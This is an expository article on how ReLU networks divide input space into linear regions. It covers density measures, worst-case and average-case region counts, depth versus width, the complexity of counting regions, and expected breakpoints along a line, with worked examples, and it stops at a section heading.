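# How densely ReLU networks divide input space into linear regions, and how far an input lies from the nearest region boundary

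## ReLU networks, their linear regions and how region density is measured

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because this function has two straight pieces, the network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and on each region the output is linear in the input (strictly, affine, with a constant gradient and a fixed offset). The number of these linear regions has been a standard measure of a network's expressive power since about 2014, according to Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The size of the regions also matters, because the distance from an input to the edge of its region is how far the input can move in any direction with the same linear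 formula still applying.

This section uses the vocabulary of the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025). A neuron, or unit, takes a list of numbers h and computes its pre-activation z = w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. The neuron outputs max(0, z), and it is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. Hidden layers are the ones before the output, and depth here means the number of hidden layers (some papers add one for the output layer). The network's output is a weighted sum plus a bias, with no ReLU. N is the total number of hidden neurons, and d is the number of input coordinates.

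### How neurons cut up the input space

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and three neurons in its first layer:

z₁ = −x, z₂ = −y, z₃ = x + y − 1.

Each pre-activation is zero along a straight line, and the three lines enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All three neurons are off inside the triangle. Exactly one neuron is on in the piece of the plane beyond each side, and two are on in the piece beyond each corner, which makes seven pieces in total. The eighth combination, all three on, never occurs, because x and y cannot both be negative and add up to more than 1.

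A second layer with one neuron computes z₄ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of the first three neurons. Beyond the left side of the triangle, only h₁ = −x is nonzero, so z₄ = −x − 1, which is zero on the vertical line x = −1. Beyond the lower left corner, h₂ = −y is also nonzero, so z₄ = −x − y − 1, which is zero on the sloped line x + y = −1. The full zero set of z₄ is a hexagon with corners (−1, 0), (−1, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, −1) and (0, −1), each on a first-layer line. The hexagon does not cross the triangle, where z₄ is −1 throughout, but it cuts each of the other six pieces in two, giving 13 pieces in total. Gaines and Bi (2026) draw an arrangement of this kind in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*.

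A neuron's bent hyperplane is the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. (A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three dimensions.) For first-layer neurons, this set is flat. For later neurons, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for almost all weights, the set coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's bent hyperplane. The whole set can form a closed shape, like the hexagon, or consist of several disconnected parts.

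The set where a neuron's pre-activation is zero can even have an interior. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, give a small example. The first layer has z₁ = x and z₂ = y, and a second-layer neuron computes h₁ + h₂ with no bias. Where x and y are both negative, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so the second-layer pre-activation is zero on an entire quadrant. Grigsby and Lindsey also proved that almost every choice of weights and biases avoids this. The exceptions have zero volume in parameter space, but they include networks with all biases set to zero, which people use in practice.

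### Activation regions and linear regions

An activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on or off at a given input. In the example, the pattern at (−2, 0.5) is on, off, off, on. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one pattern, and the example has 13 regions.

Activation regions are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. For a fixed activation pattern, each first-layer neuron restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. Within the set that satisfies all these restrictions, the first-layer outputs are linear functions of the input. Every second-layer pre-activation is therefore linear there too, and its required sign also restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. The same argument applies to each later layer. The region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

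Linear regions depend only on the output. The region boundary is the set of inputs at which the gradient of the output jumps, and the linear regions are the connected pieces that remain when this boundary is removed. They can differ from the activation regions. If the output of the example is h₄, neuron 4 is off inside the hexagon and the output there is zero, whatever the first layer does. The seven activation regions inside the hexagon therefore merge into one, which leaves seven linear regions in total. If the sign of z₄ is reversed, neuron 4 is off outside the hexagon, and the six outer pieces merge into one linear region with a hexagonal hole, which is not convex.

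In that example, a whole layer had switched off. Exact cancellation has the same effect. For instance, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so the output has no break at zero, even though both neurons switch there.

Both cases are rare in wide networks at initialization. For cancellation, Hanin and Rolnick write the gradient of the output as a sum over all paths from input to output on which every neuron is on, where each path contributes the product of its weights. If two different patterns each leave at least one neuron on in every layer, their gradients agree only when a certain polynomial in the weights equals zero, which has probability zero for weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Dead layers are possible but quickly become rare as width grows. With Gaussian random weights and biases, each neuron in a layer is on or off with equal probability, independently of the others in that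 layer once the earlier layers are fixed. A layer of width n is therefore entirely off at a given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Özkan and Hirsch (2026) use this fact in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* to show that almost every switch of a neuron produces a kink in the output. The probability is 1/2 at width 1, the width of the toy network's second layer, but about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ at width 64, so the distinction hardly matters at initialization. Training can change these probabilities, because the argument relies on random signs.

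Published region counts are not always comparable, because authors define "linear region" differently. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and their six-neuron example network has between three and seven regions depending on the definition. The highest count includes degenerate activation regions with no volume, such as a single ray. Hanin and Rolnick exclude these from their activation regions and define linear regions as open and connected, so the same network has five activation regions and three linear regions.

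### Four measures of density

Four different quantities go by names like "region density", and they are easy to confuse.

The simplest measure of region density is the number of breakpoints per unit length along a straight line through input space, where a breakpoint is a point at which the network's output changes slope. A network with a single input has one more linear region than it has breakpoints, as Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) note in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*. With more inputs, the count describes only the regions along that line.

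Boundary density is the expected (d−1)-dimensional area of region boundary per unit of d-dimensional volume. With two inputs, this is boundary length per unit area, and with one input, it is the number of breakpoints per unit length. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) define the density at a point as the expected boundary area inside a small ball around it, divided by the ball's volume, as the radius shrinks to zero. They keep the trained weights fixed and add small Gaussian noise to the biases, which spreads out boundaries that would otherwise have zero thickness. They call this density, averaged over the data, the local complexity.

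Most people take "number of regions" to mean the number of whole regions per unit volume. Özkan and Hirsch point out that, for two or more inputs, this density has no fixed relation to boundary area like the one that holds on a line.

The nearest-boundary distance is the distance from an input to the closest point on the boundary of its region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a formula for it:

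distance = minimum over neurons of |z(x) − b_z| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

Here z(x) leaves out the bias, and the neuron is on when z(x) exceeds b_z. Inside a region every pre-activation is linear, so each ratio is the distance from a point to a hyperplane. A neuron's boundary can bend where other neurons switch, but the smallest ratio is still correct because no other neuron switches on the way to the closest hyperplane. At the point (−0.7, 0.5) in the toy network, the four ratios are 0.7, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.3, so the nearest boundary, a side of the hexagon, is 0.3 away. The formula finds the nearest switch of any neuron, even one that does not change the slope of the output. At (0.2, 0.3), inside the triangle, it gives 0.2, although with output h₄ the slope does not change until a distance of 1.06. This seldom matters in wide random networks, where nearly every switch changes the slope.

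Two ways of dividing a unit square show how far the measures can diverge. The first uses ten evenly spaced vertical lines, with the outermost lines half a spacing from the edges. The second uses five vertical and five horizontal lines, with each set spaced by the same rule. A network with one hidden layer of ten neurons can produce either division.

| Measure | Ten vertical lines | Five vertical, five horizontal |
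|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints along a horizontal unit segment | 10 | 5 |
| Breakpoints along a vertical unit segment | 0 | 5 |
| Boundary length per unit area | 10 | 10 |
| Regions in the square | 11 | 36 |
| Average nearest-boundary distance | 0.025 | 0.033 |

The grid has more than three times as many regions and the same amount of boundary, but the average distance to the boundary is larger. The number of regions alone therefore doesn't determine how close a typical input is to a boundary.

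These measurements also depend on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and the first-layer weights shrink so that the network computes the same function of the picture, distances grow by a factor of 255. Breakpoints per unit length and boundary density fall by the same factor, while regions per unit volume fall by a factor of 255^d, where d is the input dimension, which is extremely large for an image.

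### Worst case, average case and He initialization

All four quantities depend on the weights and biases as well as on the architecture. A network whose weights and biases are all zero has exactly one linear region, while carefully chosen values can make the number of regions grow exponentially with depth. A worst-case result takes the maximum over all possible weights and biases, so it describes what an architecture could do. An average-case result treats the weights and biases as random and takes the expected value, which describes what a network typically does before training. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) remarks that randomly initialized deep networks have, on average, far fewer regions than the maximum. Average-case results for the nearest-boundary distance usually also average over the choice of input.

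The average is usually taken over networks with He initialization, which draws weights independently with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU, which halves the mean square of a pre-activation that is symmetric around zero. Summing n such outputs with weights of variance 2/n restores the original mean square. Kogan and colleagues derive this for very wide networks, where the variance of the pre-activations rises from one layer to the next only by the variance of the bias. With a factor other than 2, the signal would grow or shrink geometrically with depth.

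He's rule sets only the weights, so the biases must be chosen separately. If they are all zero, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, so every activation region is a cone with its tip at the origin. To avoid this, Hanin and Rolnick draw the biases in their experiments from a normal distribution with variance 10⁻⁶, a standard deviation of 0.001. Multiplying all the biases by ten expands the whole pattern of regions tenfold around the origin. The total number of regions stays the same, but boundary density at corresponding points drops to a tenth. Any statement about *local* density therefore depends on an assumption about the biases, even when it mentions only the number of neurons.

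### The running example

One of the networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained and mapped has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, so N = 192. Its inputs are 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, so d = 784. Everything that follows uses two versions of this network as a worked example, because it is small enough for calculation by hand and has published measurements to compare with.

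The version with two inputs is the practical one for counting regions. Under He initialization its first-layer weights have variance 1, and the weights into the second and third hidden layers have variance 2/64, a standard deviation of about 0.18. An activation pattern is a list of 192 ons and offs, so there are 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, conceivable patterns. With two inputs, a computer can count exactly how many occur by keeping a list of polygons in the input plane and adding the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. Each new neuron splits a polygon in two if its pre-activation has different signs at the polygon's corners, and otherwise leaves it whole. This becomes infeasible with many inputs. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

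Distances are far easier to compute, so the example keeps all 784 inputs for them. The first-layer weights now have variance 2/784 (a standard deviation of about 0.05), and the other layers are as before. One pass through the network gives the 192 pre-activations at an image, and the chain rule gives their gradients. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of the 192 ratios of a pre-activation's absolute value to the norm of its gradient.

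## The largest possible number of regions

A network of fixed architecture can have far more regions than neurons for some choices of weights and biases. An exact formula gives the maximum for networks with one hidden layer. Most known results for deeper networks are upper and lower bounds on the maximum, which differ by a factor of less than four in the running example with two inputs.

### One hidden layer

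Each neuron in a single hidden layer contributes one hyperplane, so a layer of m neurons creates at most as many regions as m hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space into. In the plane, where hyperplanes are lines, we can count the regions by adding one line at a time. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k + 1 stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds at most k + 1 regions. Starting from a single region, m lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) regions, which equals 1 + m + m(m−1)/2. Three lines can give seven regions, as they do in the first layer of the toy network.

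The same argument works in any dimension, because the older hyperplanes cut a new hyperplane into pieces just as lines cut a plane. If R(m, d) is the maximum, then R(m, d) = R(m−1, d) + R(m−1, d−1), and the solution is

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Thomas Zaslavsky published this formula in 1975. An arrangement reaches the maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines in a plane means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use it as the exact maximum for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

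If the running example had all 192 neurons in one layer and two inputs, the formula would give 1 + 192 + 18,336 = 18,529 regions. When there are few inputs and many neurons, the last term dominates and the count grows roughly like m^d/d!, so for d = 2, doubling the number of neurons about quadruples the number of regions. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^m, so every possible activation pattern occurs somewhere in the input space.

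### How depth multiplies regions

A first layer can map many parts of the input space to the same values, so whatever the later layers do with those values is repeated in each part, just as one cut through a folded sheet of paper marks every layer of the fold.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives the simplest example, with a single input between 0 and 1. One fold is the function

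f(x) = max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)).

The tent function f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. A ReLU network can compute it with three neurons, two that take x as input and one that combines their outputs. f maps both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6. Applying f again maps the four inputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.8. The graph of f(f(x)) has one tooth, a rise from 0 to 1 and a fall back to 0, in each half of the interval, so it has four straight pieces. Applying f k times gives 2^(k−1) teeth and 2^k pieces, with slopes of plus or minus 2^k.

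A sawtooth with 2^n teeth therefore takes n + 1 folds, which use 3n + 3 neurons. Adding an output neuron gives the total of 3n + 4 that Hanin and Rolnick quote. For n = 10, 34 neurons make 1,024 teeth. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 2,047 neurons to make the same sawtooth, because the sawtooth has 2,047 breakpoints inside the interval and each hidden neuron adds at most one.

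The gap arises because adding two functions with p and q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while composing them can give pq. A network adds the outputs of neurons in the same layer and composes successive layers. Telgarsky used this to bound the classification error on 2^k evenly spaced points labeled alternately 0 and 1. A network with 2k layers of two neurons each can label all the points correctly, but a network with l layers of at most m neurons each mislabels at least a sixth of them whenever m ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1). For k = 23, this means that 46 layers of two neurons are enough to label every point correctly, while any two-layer network with up to 512 neurons per layer mislabels at least a sixth of them.

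With more inputs, the same trick works on each coordinate separately. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) had already shown that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of hidden units, in the limit of many layers. Montúfar and colleagues improved the construction so that the advantage appears at moderate depth. They divide a layer of n neurons into d groups of p = ⌊n/d⌋ neurons (n/d rounded down), one group per coordinate. A group that computes

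max(0, x), max(0, 2(x − 1)), max(0, 2(x − 2)), …, max(0, 2(x − p + 1))

folds its coordinate p times if the next layer adds these outputs with alternating signs. The sum climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, drops back to 0 at x = 2, climbs again, and so on. Doing this for all d coordinates sends p^d unit cubes onto the same unit cube. Every layer except the last folds in this way, and the last layer cuts the final cube with hyperplanes in general position. A network with L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least d, can therefore have at least

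⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

regions.

In the running example with two inputs, each group has 32 neurons, so the first layer folds a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares onto one. The second layer does the same, so 1,048,576 small squares all land on the same unit square. The 64 neurons of the third layer cut that square into 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 pieces. Multiplying the two counts gives 2,182,086,656 regions, nearly 118,000 times the maximum for the same 192 neurons in one layer.

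That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of depth, because three layers of 64 neurons have many more connections than one layer of 192. With two inputs and one output, the three-layer network has 8,577 weights and biases, while the single-layer network has 769. A single layer of 2,144 neurons also has 8,577 parameters, and its maximum is 2,299,441 regions. The figure for three layers of 64 is still about 950 times as large.

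Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, work out how the maximum grows with the number of parameters Λ when the widths can be chosen freely. For d inputs and T hidden layers, it grows like Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉), where ⌈T/2⌉ is T/2 rounded up. With two inputs, this gives Λ² for one or two hidden layers and Λ⁴ for three. The second layer does not raise the exponent because connecting two wide layers of width n takes about n² weights, so each can be only about √Λ wide. With three layers, a narrow middle layer keeps the number of weights low enough for the first and third layers both to be wide.

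### Upper bounds and the effect of narrow layers

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) prove upper bounds on the maximum in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer's neurons cut the regions formed by the layers before it with hyperplanes. Zaslavsky's formula limits the number of pieces each region is cut into, but the relevant dimension can be smaller than d, because later layers cannot restore a dimension lost in an earlier one. If only one neuron of some earlier layer is on in a region, all later layers depend on that neuron's output alone, so their hyperplanes within the region are parallel. If no neuron in that earlier layer is on, the later layers receive a constant and cannot divide the region.

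Their bound accounts for these losses by summing the products C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L) over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L such that each j_l is at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. Here n_k − j_k represents the number of neurons that are on in layer k, which limits the dimension available to later layers.

For three layers of 64 and two inputs, the tightest limit is always d = 2, so the sum factors into 2,081³, or about 9.01 billion. Serra and colleagues also raised the lower bound by changing the weights in the construction of Montúfar and colleagues. In the original construction, the part of the line where a whole group is off collapses to a point and is wasted. The new weights use that part, so each group folds its coordinate p + 1 times, provided every layer has at least 3d neurons. The running example then reaches 33⁴ × 2,081 regions, or about 2.47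 billion. Its true maximum lies between this figure and the upper bound of 9.01 billion.

The bound depends on a narrow layer's position as well as its size. If the 192 neurons sit in layers of 2, 95 and 95, again with two inputs, the bound falls from 9.01 billion to about 20.8 million. In the reverse order, 95, 95 and 2, it is about 83.2 million, four times as high. A narrow layer adds few cuts of its own in either position, but at the start it also limits the layers after it. Its two neurons make four regions and are both on in only one of them, so the later layers can use both dimensions only in that region.

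To look for this effect in real networks, Serra and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST digits for each way of dividing 22 neurons between two hidden layers, then counted the regions exactly. They found a similar asymmetry between the first and second layers, although the bound only limits how many regions are possible.

For a network with one input and at least three neurons in every layer, the maximum number of regions is exactly (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1). Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the same product limits the number of pieces along any straight line through an input space of any dimension. On each interval where the earlier layers are linear, a neuron can switch on or off at most once, so a layer of n neurons divides the interval into at most n + 1 pieces. With three layers of 64 neurons, a line can cross at most 65³ = 274,625 pieces, even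 if the network has 784 inputs.

The advantage of depth depends heavily on the number of inputs. These are the maxima for 192 neurons, calculated from Zaslavsky's formula and the bounds of Serra and colleagues:

| Inputs | One layer of 192 | Three layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 274,625 |
| 2 | 18,529 | between 2.47 billion and 9.01 billion |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | between 1.5 × 10²⁸ and 6.2 × 10³³ |
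| 784 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | at most about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ |

In the last row the order reverses, and the single layer has the higher maximum. Serra and colleagues proved that whenever a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, one layer can have strictly more regions than several equal layers with the same total number of neurons. The single layer can realize all 2¹⁹² on/off patterns of its neurons, but a deep network cannot, because where few first-layer neurons are on, that layer's output varies in too few dimensions for the later layers to realize every pattern. Small networks on images often have more inputs than neurons, so for them the usual claim that depth gives exponentially more regions can be false even for the largest possible number of regions.

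### Why the extreme counts are fragile

Montúfar and colleagues point out that their counts do not require infinitely precise weights. Every linear region has some volume, so a sufficiently small change to the weights cannot reduce the number of regions. Networks with billions of regions therefore occupy a positive volume of parameter space, and random weights have a nonzero chance of producing such a network.

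Telgarsky's sawtooth keeps its many pieces only if changes to the network's weights and biases are very small. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to these parameters, most of the teeth disappeared, leaving a much simpler function with far fewer pieces.

To see how this happens in a single fold, suppose the noise shifts only the bias of the second neuron, from −0.5 to −0.4, which is one standard deviation. The fold now peaks at x = 0.4, where it reaches 0.8 instead of 1. It returns to zero at x = 0.8, and the outer ReLU outputs zero for the remaining fifth of the interval. The later layers receive the same value for every input in that fifth, so they can no longer create teeth there. The same shift at a later fold still flattens a fifth of the original inputs if the earlier folds are exact, because exact folds spread the inputs evenly over the interval.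 Noise of this size affects every fold, and its effect differs from fold to fold.

Much smaller errors also remove regions. With 11 folds, the last ten divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,024 pieces. If the first fold peaks more than about 0.001 below 1, its output never reaches the last of those pieces, and the regions that depended on that piece disappear. Each additional fold halves this margin. This sensitivity is also why exponential counts are a poor guide to typical networks. With random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

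A related objection to using the sawtooth as evidence for the advantage of depth is that each fold doubles the slope. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's complexity by a norm that accounts for this compounded scaling, instead of by counting neurons. The norm needed to represent the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of folds at any depth of at least two, and extra layers reduce it little or not at all. Whether the sawtooth shows a real advantage of depth therefore depends on whether the number of neurons or the size of the slopes is the tighter constraint.

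### Networks built to keep their regions

*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) restricts the network to weights that always produce exponentially many regions, which random weights almost never do. Each layer has a peak location a between 0 and 1, which does not have to be the midpoint. Its fold rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = a, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. Wherever the peak is, the fold covers the whole interval twice, so a network with k such layers has 2^k linear pieces. Gradient descent adjusts the peak locations, which determine the ordinary weights.

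A single sawtooth is not a useful output, so the network adds up the sawtooth waves from all its layers with shrinking coefficients. With symmetric folds and coefficients of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, subtracting the waves from x approximates x² more closely with each added wave. For general peak locations, Milkert and colleagues derive the coefficients the sum needs to approach a smooth curve. Each layer uses four neurons: two for the fold, one for the running sum and one for a shrinking bias. After this "pretraining" phase, they remove the restriction and train all the weights in the usual way.

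They tested networks with five hidden layers of four neurons on four one-dimensional curves, training 30 networks of each kind on 500 points. These are the lowest mean squared errors:

| Curve | He initialization | Restricted pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.86 × 10⁻⁸ |
| x¹¹ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁷ |
| sine | 4.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.06 × 10⁻⁸ |
| tanh(3x) | 5.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.82 × 10⁻⁸ |

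The average errors differ even more, partly because around half of the ordinary networks collapsed when a whole layer switched off. Starting from the special weights and skipping the restricted phase helped a lot for x³ (7.63 × 10⁻⁷) but hardly at all for x¹¹ (1.86 × 10⁻⁵). The advantage also held at new points. When the networks were trained on only ten points of each curve, the error between those points fell by a factor of about 43 for x³ and about 3 for x¹¹.

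At this size, most of these gains seem to come from using neurons that ordinary training wastes, not from exponential growth in the number of pieces. Five folds make only 32 pieces, and a single layer of 20 neurons can already make about 20. The best approximation of x³ by n straight pieces has a mean squared error of roughly 0.0093/n⁴, so the best ordinary network did about as well as five well-placed pieces, and the best restricted one about as well as 18. Twenty well-placed pieces would reach about 6 × 10⁻⁸, a lower error than either network's. The experiments don't test whether the exponential count helps in deeper networks.

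The method is also hard to extend. It directly represents only convex one-dimensional curves with a certain self-similarity, so functions of several inputs need combinations of many small one-dimensional networks. Two of these networks together fitted the cube of the distance from the origin in the plane with an error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for an ordinary network. Milkert and colleagues also built the method into the final layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and retrained those layers on the ImageNet photo collection. The modified network was ahead early in training, but both versions ended with comparable accuracy. Milkert and colleagues suggest that classification may not need very precise boundaries.

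### How hard it is to count regions exactly

The bounds apply to an architecture, so finding the number of regions in a particular network requires counting them. Serra and colleagues did this by giving each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, then having an optimization program list every combination of values that some input can produce. This worked with 22 hidden neurons, but is likely to be difficult for much larger networks.

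Counting regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. Zaslavsky's formula takes seconds to evaluate, but it applies only in general position, and the hard cases are far from it. For example, a network can be built from a graph, with one input per node and one neuron per edge, so that the neuron for the edge between nodes i and j switches where x_i = x_j. Each region then corresponds to a way of putting arrows on the edges without creating a loop, and counting those is #P-complete. Stargalla and colleagues use this link between networks and hyperplane arrangements in their proof.

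For a network with one hidden layer, it is easy to tell whether the output has more than one linear region by checking whether the changes of slope cancel at each hyperplane. Stargalla and colleagues proved that the same question is NP-complete for networks with two hidden layers. They start from a logical formula with true-or-false variables and build a network with one input per variable. Its output is zero except for small bumps near the 0-or-1 inputs that satisfy the formula, so it has more than one region exactly when the formula can be satisfied. This result applies to definitions of regions based on the output. For activation regions the question is trivial, because any nonzero first-layer weight gives at least two.

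Approximate counting is no easier in general. A third hidden layer can shape the bumps so that each satisfying assignment contributes exactly 2^d regions, and a formula with k solutions gives 1 + k·2^d regions in total. A fast algorithm that always got within a factor smaller than 2^d + 1 of the true count could distinguish k = 0 from k = 1, and so would solve an NP-hard problem. For 784 inputs, that factor is about 10²³⁶. The difficulty has little to do with the number of regions, because a network with k = 1 has very few compared with the maximum.

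These results all concern the worst possible network, so they don't rule out a method that is fast on trained networks. Stargalla and colleagues name finding one as a direction for future work. Memory is less of an obstacle than time, because a program counting activation regions can go through all 2^N patterns one at a time, check whether any input produces each pattern, and store only a running total.

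## Expected number of boundaries crossed along a line

Random weights produce far fewer regions than these maxima allow. If the running example has a single input, its three layers of 64 neurons can divide the line into at most 274,625 regions. With He initialization and random biases, the average is about 193, one more than the number of neurons. A single layer of 192 neurons also gives 193. Depth has almost no effect on the average count over the whole line, but it affects where the breakpoints fall.

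The one-input case also applies to straight lines through an input space of any dimension, because a network restricted to such a line has a single input, the position t along the line.

### Why each neuron adds about one breakpoint

A neuron's pre-activation at point t on the line is g(t) + b, where g(t) is the weighted sum of its inputs and b is its bias. The neuron switches where g(t) crosses −b, so the number of switches is the number of times the graph of g crosses a horizontal level at a random height.

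Suppose that g zigzags across an interval of length 1 in 100 straight stretches, with slopes of plus and minus 1. Each stretch rises or falls by only 0.01, so the zigzag fits into a band of height 0.01. If the bias has a standard normal distribution, the level lands in that band with probability at most 0.004. When it does, it crosses the graph 100 times, so the average number of crossings is at most 0.4. A single straight stretch with slope 1 covers a band of height 1 and crosses any level in it once, so its average is also at most 0.4. The extra stretches don't raise the bound because each one is too small for a random level to hit often.

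For a general g, with p the probability density of the bias, the average number of crossings in an interval is

∫ |g′(t)| · p(−g(t)) dt.

The expected number of crossings is at most the maximum of the bias density p, times the average steepness of the weighted sum g, times the length of the interval. A neuron can therefore cross a random level many times on average over a given interval only if its weighted sum is steep or its bias is confined to a narrow range.

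Hanin and Rolnick use this reasoning to explain why layers do not multiply the number of regions on average. When He initialization keeps the typical slope about the same from layer to layer and the biases are random, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints, however many its inputs already have. In Telgarsky's sawtooth, which has doubling slopes and exactly placed biases, each layer does cut every existing piece into more pieces, as is commonly assumed, so the count grows exponentially with depth.

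### Deriving the density

The argument so far gives "a constant number" of breakpoints per neuron. We can find this constant for a network with one input, He-initialized weights, and normally distributed biases with standard deviation s.

A first-layer neuron computes z = wt + b, where w and b are independent normal variables with mean zero, w has variance 2, and b has standard deviation s. The neuron switches exactly once, at t = −b/w. The ratio of two such variables has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, so the density of the switching point is √2·s / (π(2t² + s²)).

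Neurons in later layers take more work because their pre-activations can change slope along the line. Özkan and Hirsch hold the weights and biases of the earlier layers fixed. The points where neurons in those layers switch divide the line into cells, and within each cell every earlier output is linear in t. The new neuron's pre-activation in that cell is therefore U + Vt, where U and V are jointly normal because they are sums of normal variables. Its slope can change at the edges between cells, but the neuron almost never switches there, because its random bias would have to take one exact value. Every switch therefore belongs to a single neuron, so adding up the neurons' zeros counts each switch once.

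The Kac–Rice formula, a standard tool for counting the zeros of random functions, then applies inside each cell. A line with slope V has a zero in a short interval of length dt only if its height at the start of the interval is within |V|dt of zero, on the appropriate side. The expected number of zeros per unit length at t is therefore

(density of z(t) at zero) × (average of |V| when z(t) = 0).

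Write S for the variance of z(t), Q for the variance of its slope and C for the covariance between the two. The density at zero is 1/√(2πS). When z(t) = 0, the slope is normal with mean zero and variance Q − C²/S, so its average absolute value is √(2/π) · √(Q − C²/S). Multiplying the two gives

(1/π) · √(Q/S − C²/S²).

With the earlier layers fixed, this expression is exact at any width. The bias must be random so that no pre-activation is zero across a whole cell.

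What remains is to find S, Q and C. If the previous layer has n neurons with outputs hᵢ and slopes hᵢ′, then

S = s² + (2/n) Σ hᵢ², Q = (2/n) Σ (hᵢ′)², C = (2/n) Σ hᵢhᵢ′.

In a wide layer these averages settle down to fixed values, and He's factor of 2 cancels the halving by the ReLU. Q therefore stays at 2 and C at 2t in every layer, while S starts at 2t² + s² and gains another s² from the biases of each new layer. In layer l, S = 2t² + ls². Substituting these values gives the expected number of breakpoints per neuron and unit length:

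ρ_l(t) = √(2l)·s / (π(2t² + ls²)).

Kogan and colleagues had found the same density in December 2025 by a different method. In the limit of infinite width, a neuron's pre-activations at two nearby inputs t and t + ε are normal variables whose correlation is just below 1. If their correlation is cos θ, they have opposite signs with probability θ/π. Kogan and colleagues calculate that θ is approximately √(2l)·s·ε / (2t² + ls²), and summing θ/π over many short intervals gives the integral of ρ_l.

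This calculation describes the limiting random function. Özkan and Hirsch point out that such a limit does not by itself control the zeros of a finite network, which could have small wiggles around zero that disappear in the limit. Their September 2026 proof starts with the finite network and then lets the widths grow. It shows that the average number of breakpoints in any bounded interval is the sum of the layers' integrals, each multiplied by the layer's width, plus an error that grows more slowly than N. The number of layers must stay fixed as the widths grow, so the theorem does not cover networks much deeper than they are wide.

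The integral of ρ_l from a to b is

(1/π) · [arctan(√2·b / (√l·s)) − arctan(√2·a / (√l·s))].

Over the whole line the bracket equals π, so the expected number of breakpoints per neuron is 1 for every layer and every value of s. A wide network with N neurons therefore has on average about N breakpoints on the whole line, and about N + 1 linear regions.

A first-layer neuron switches exactly once along the line, but the count varies for later neurons. At the far right of the line, a second-layer neuron's sign depends only on first-layer neurons with positive slopes, and at the far left only on those with negative slopes. The two signs are independent, so they agree half the time. When they agree, the neuron switches an even number of times, either never or at least twice.

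### An example on a bounded interval

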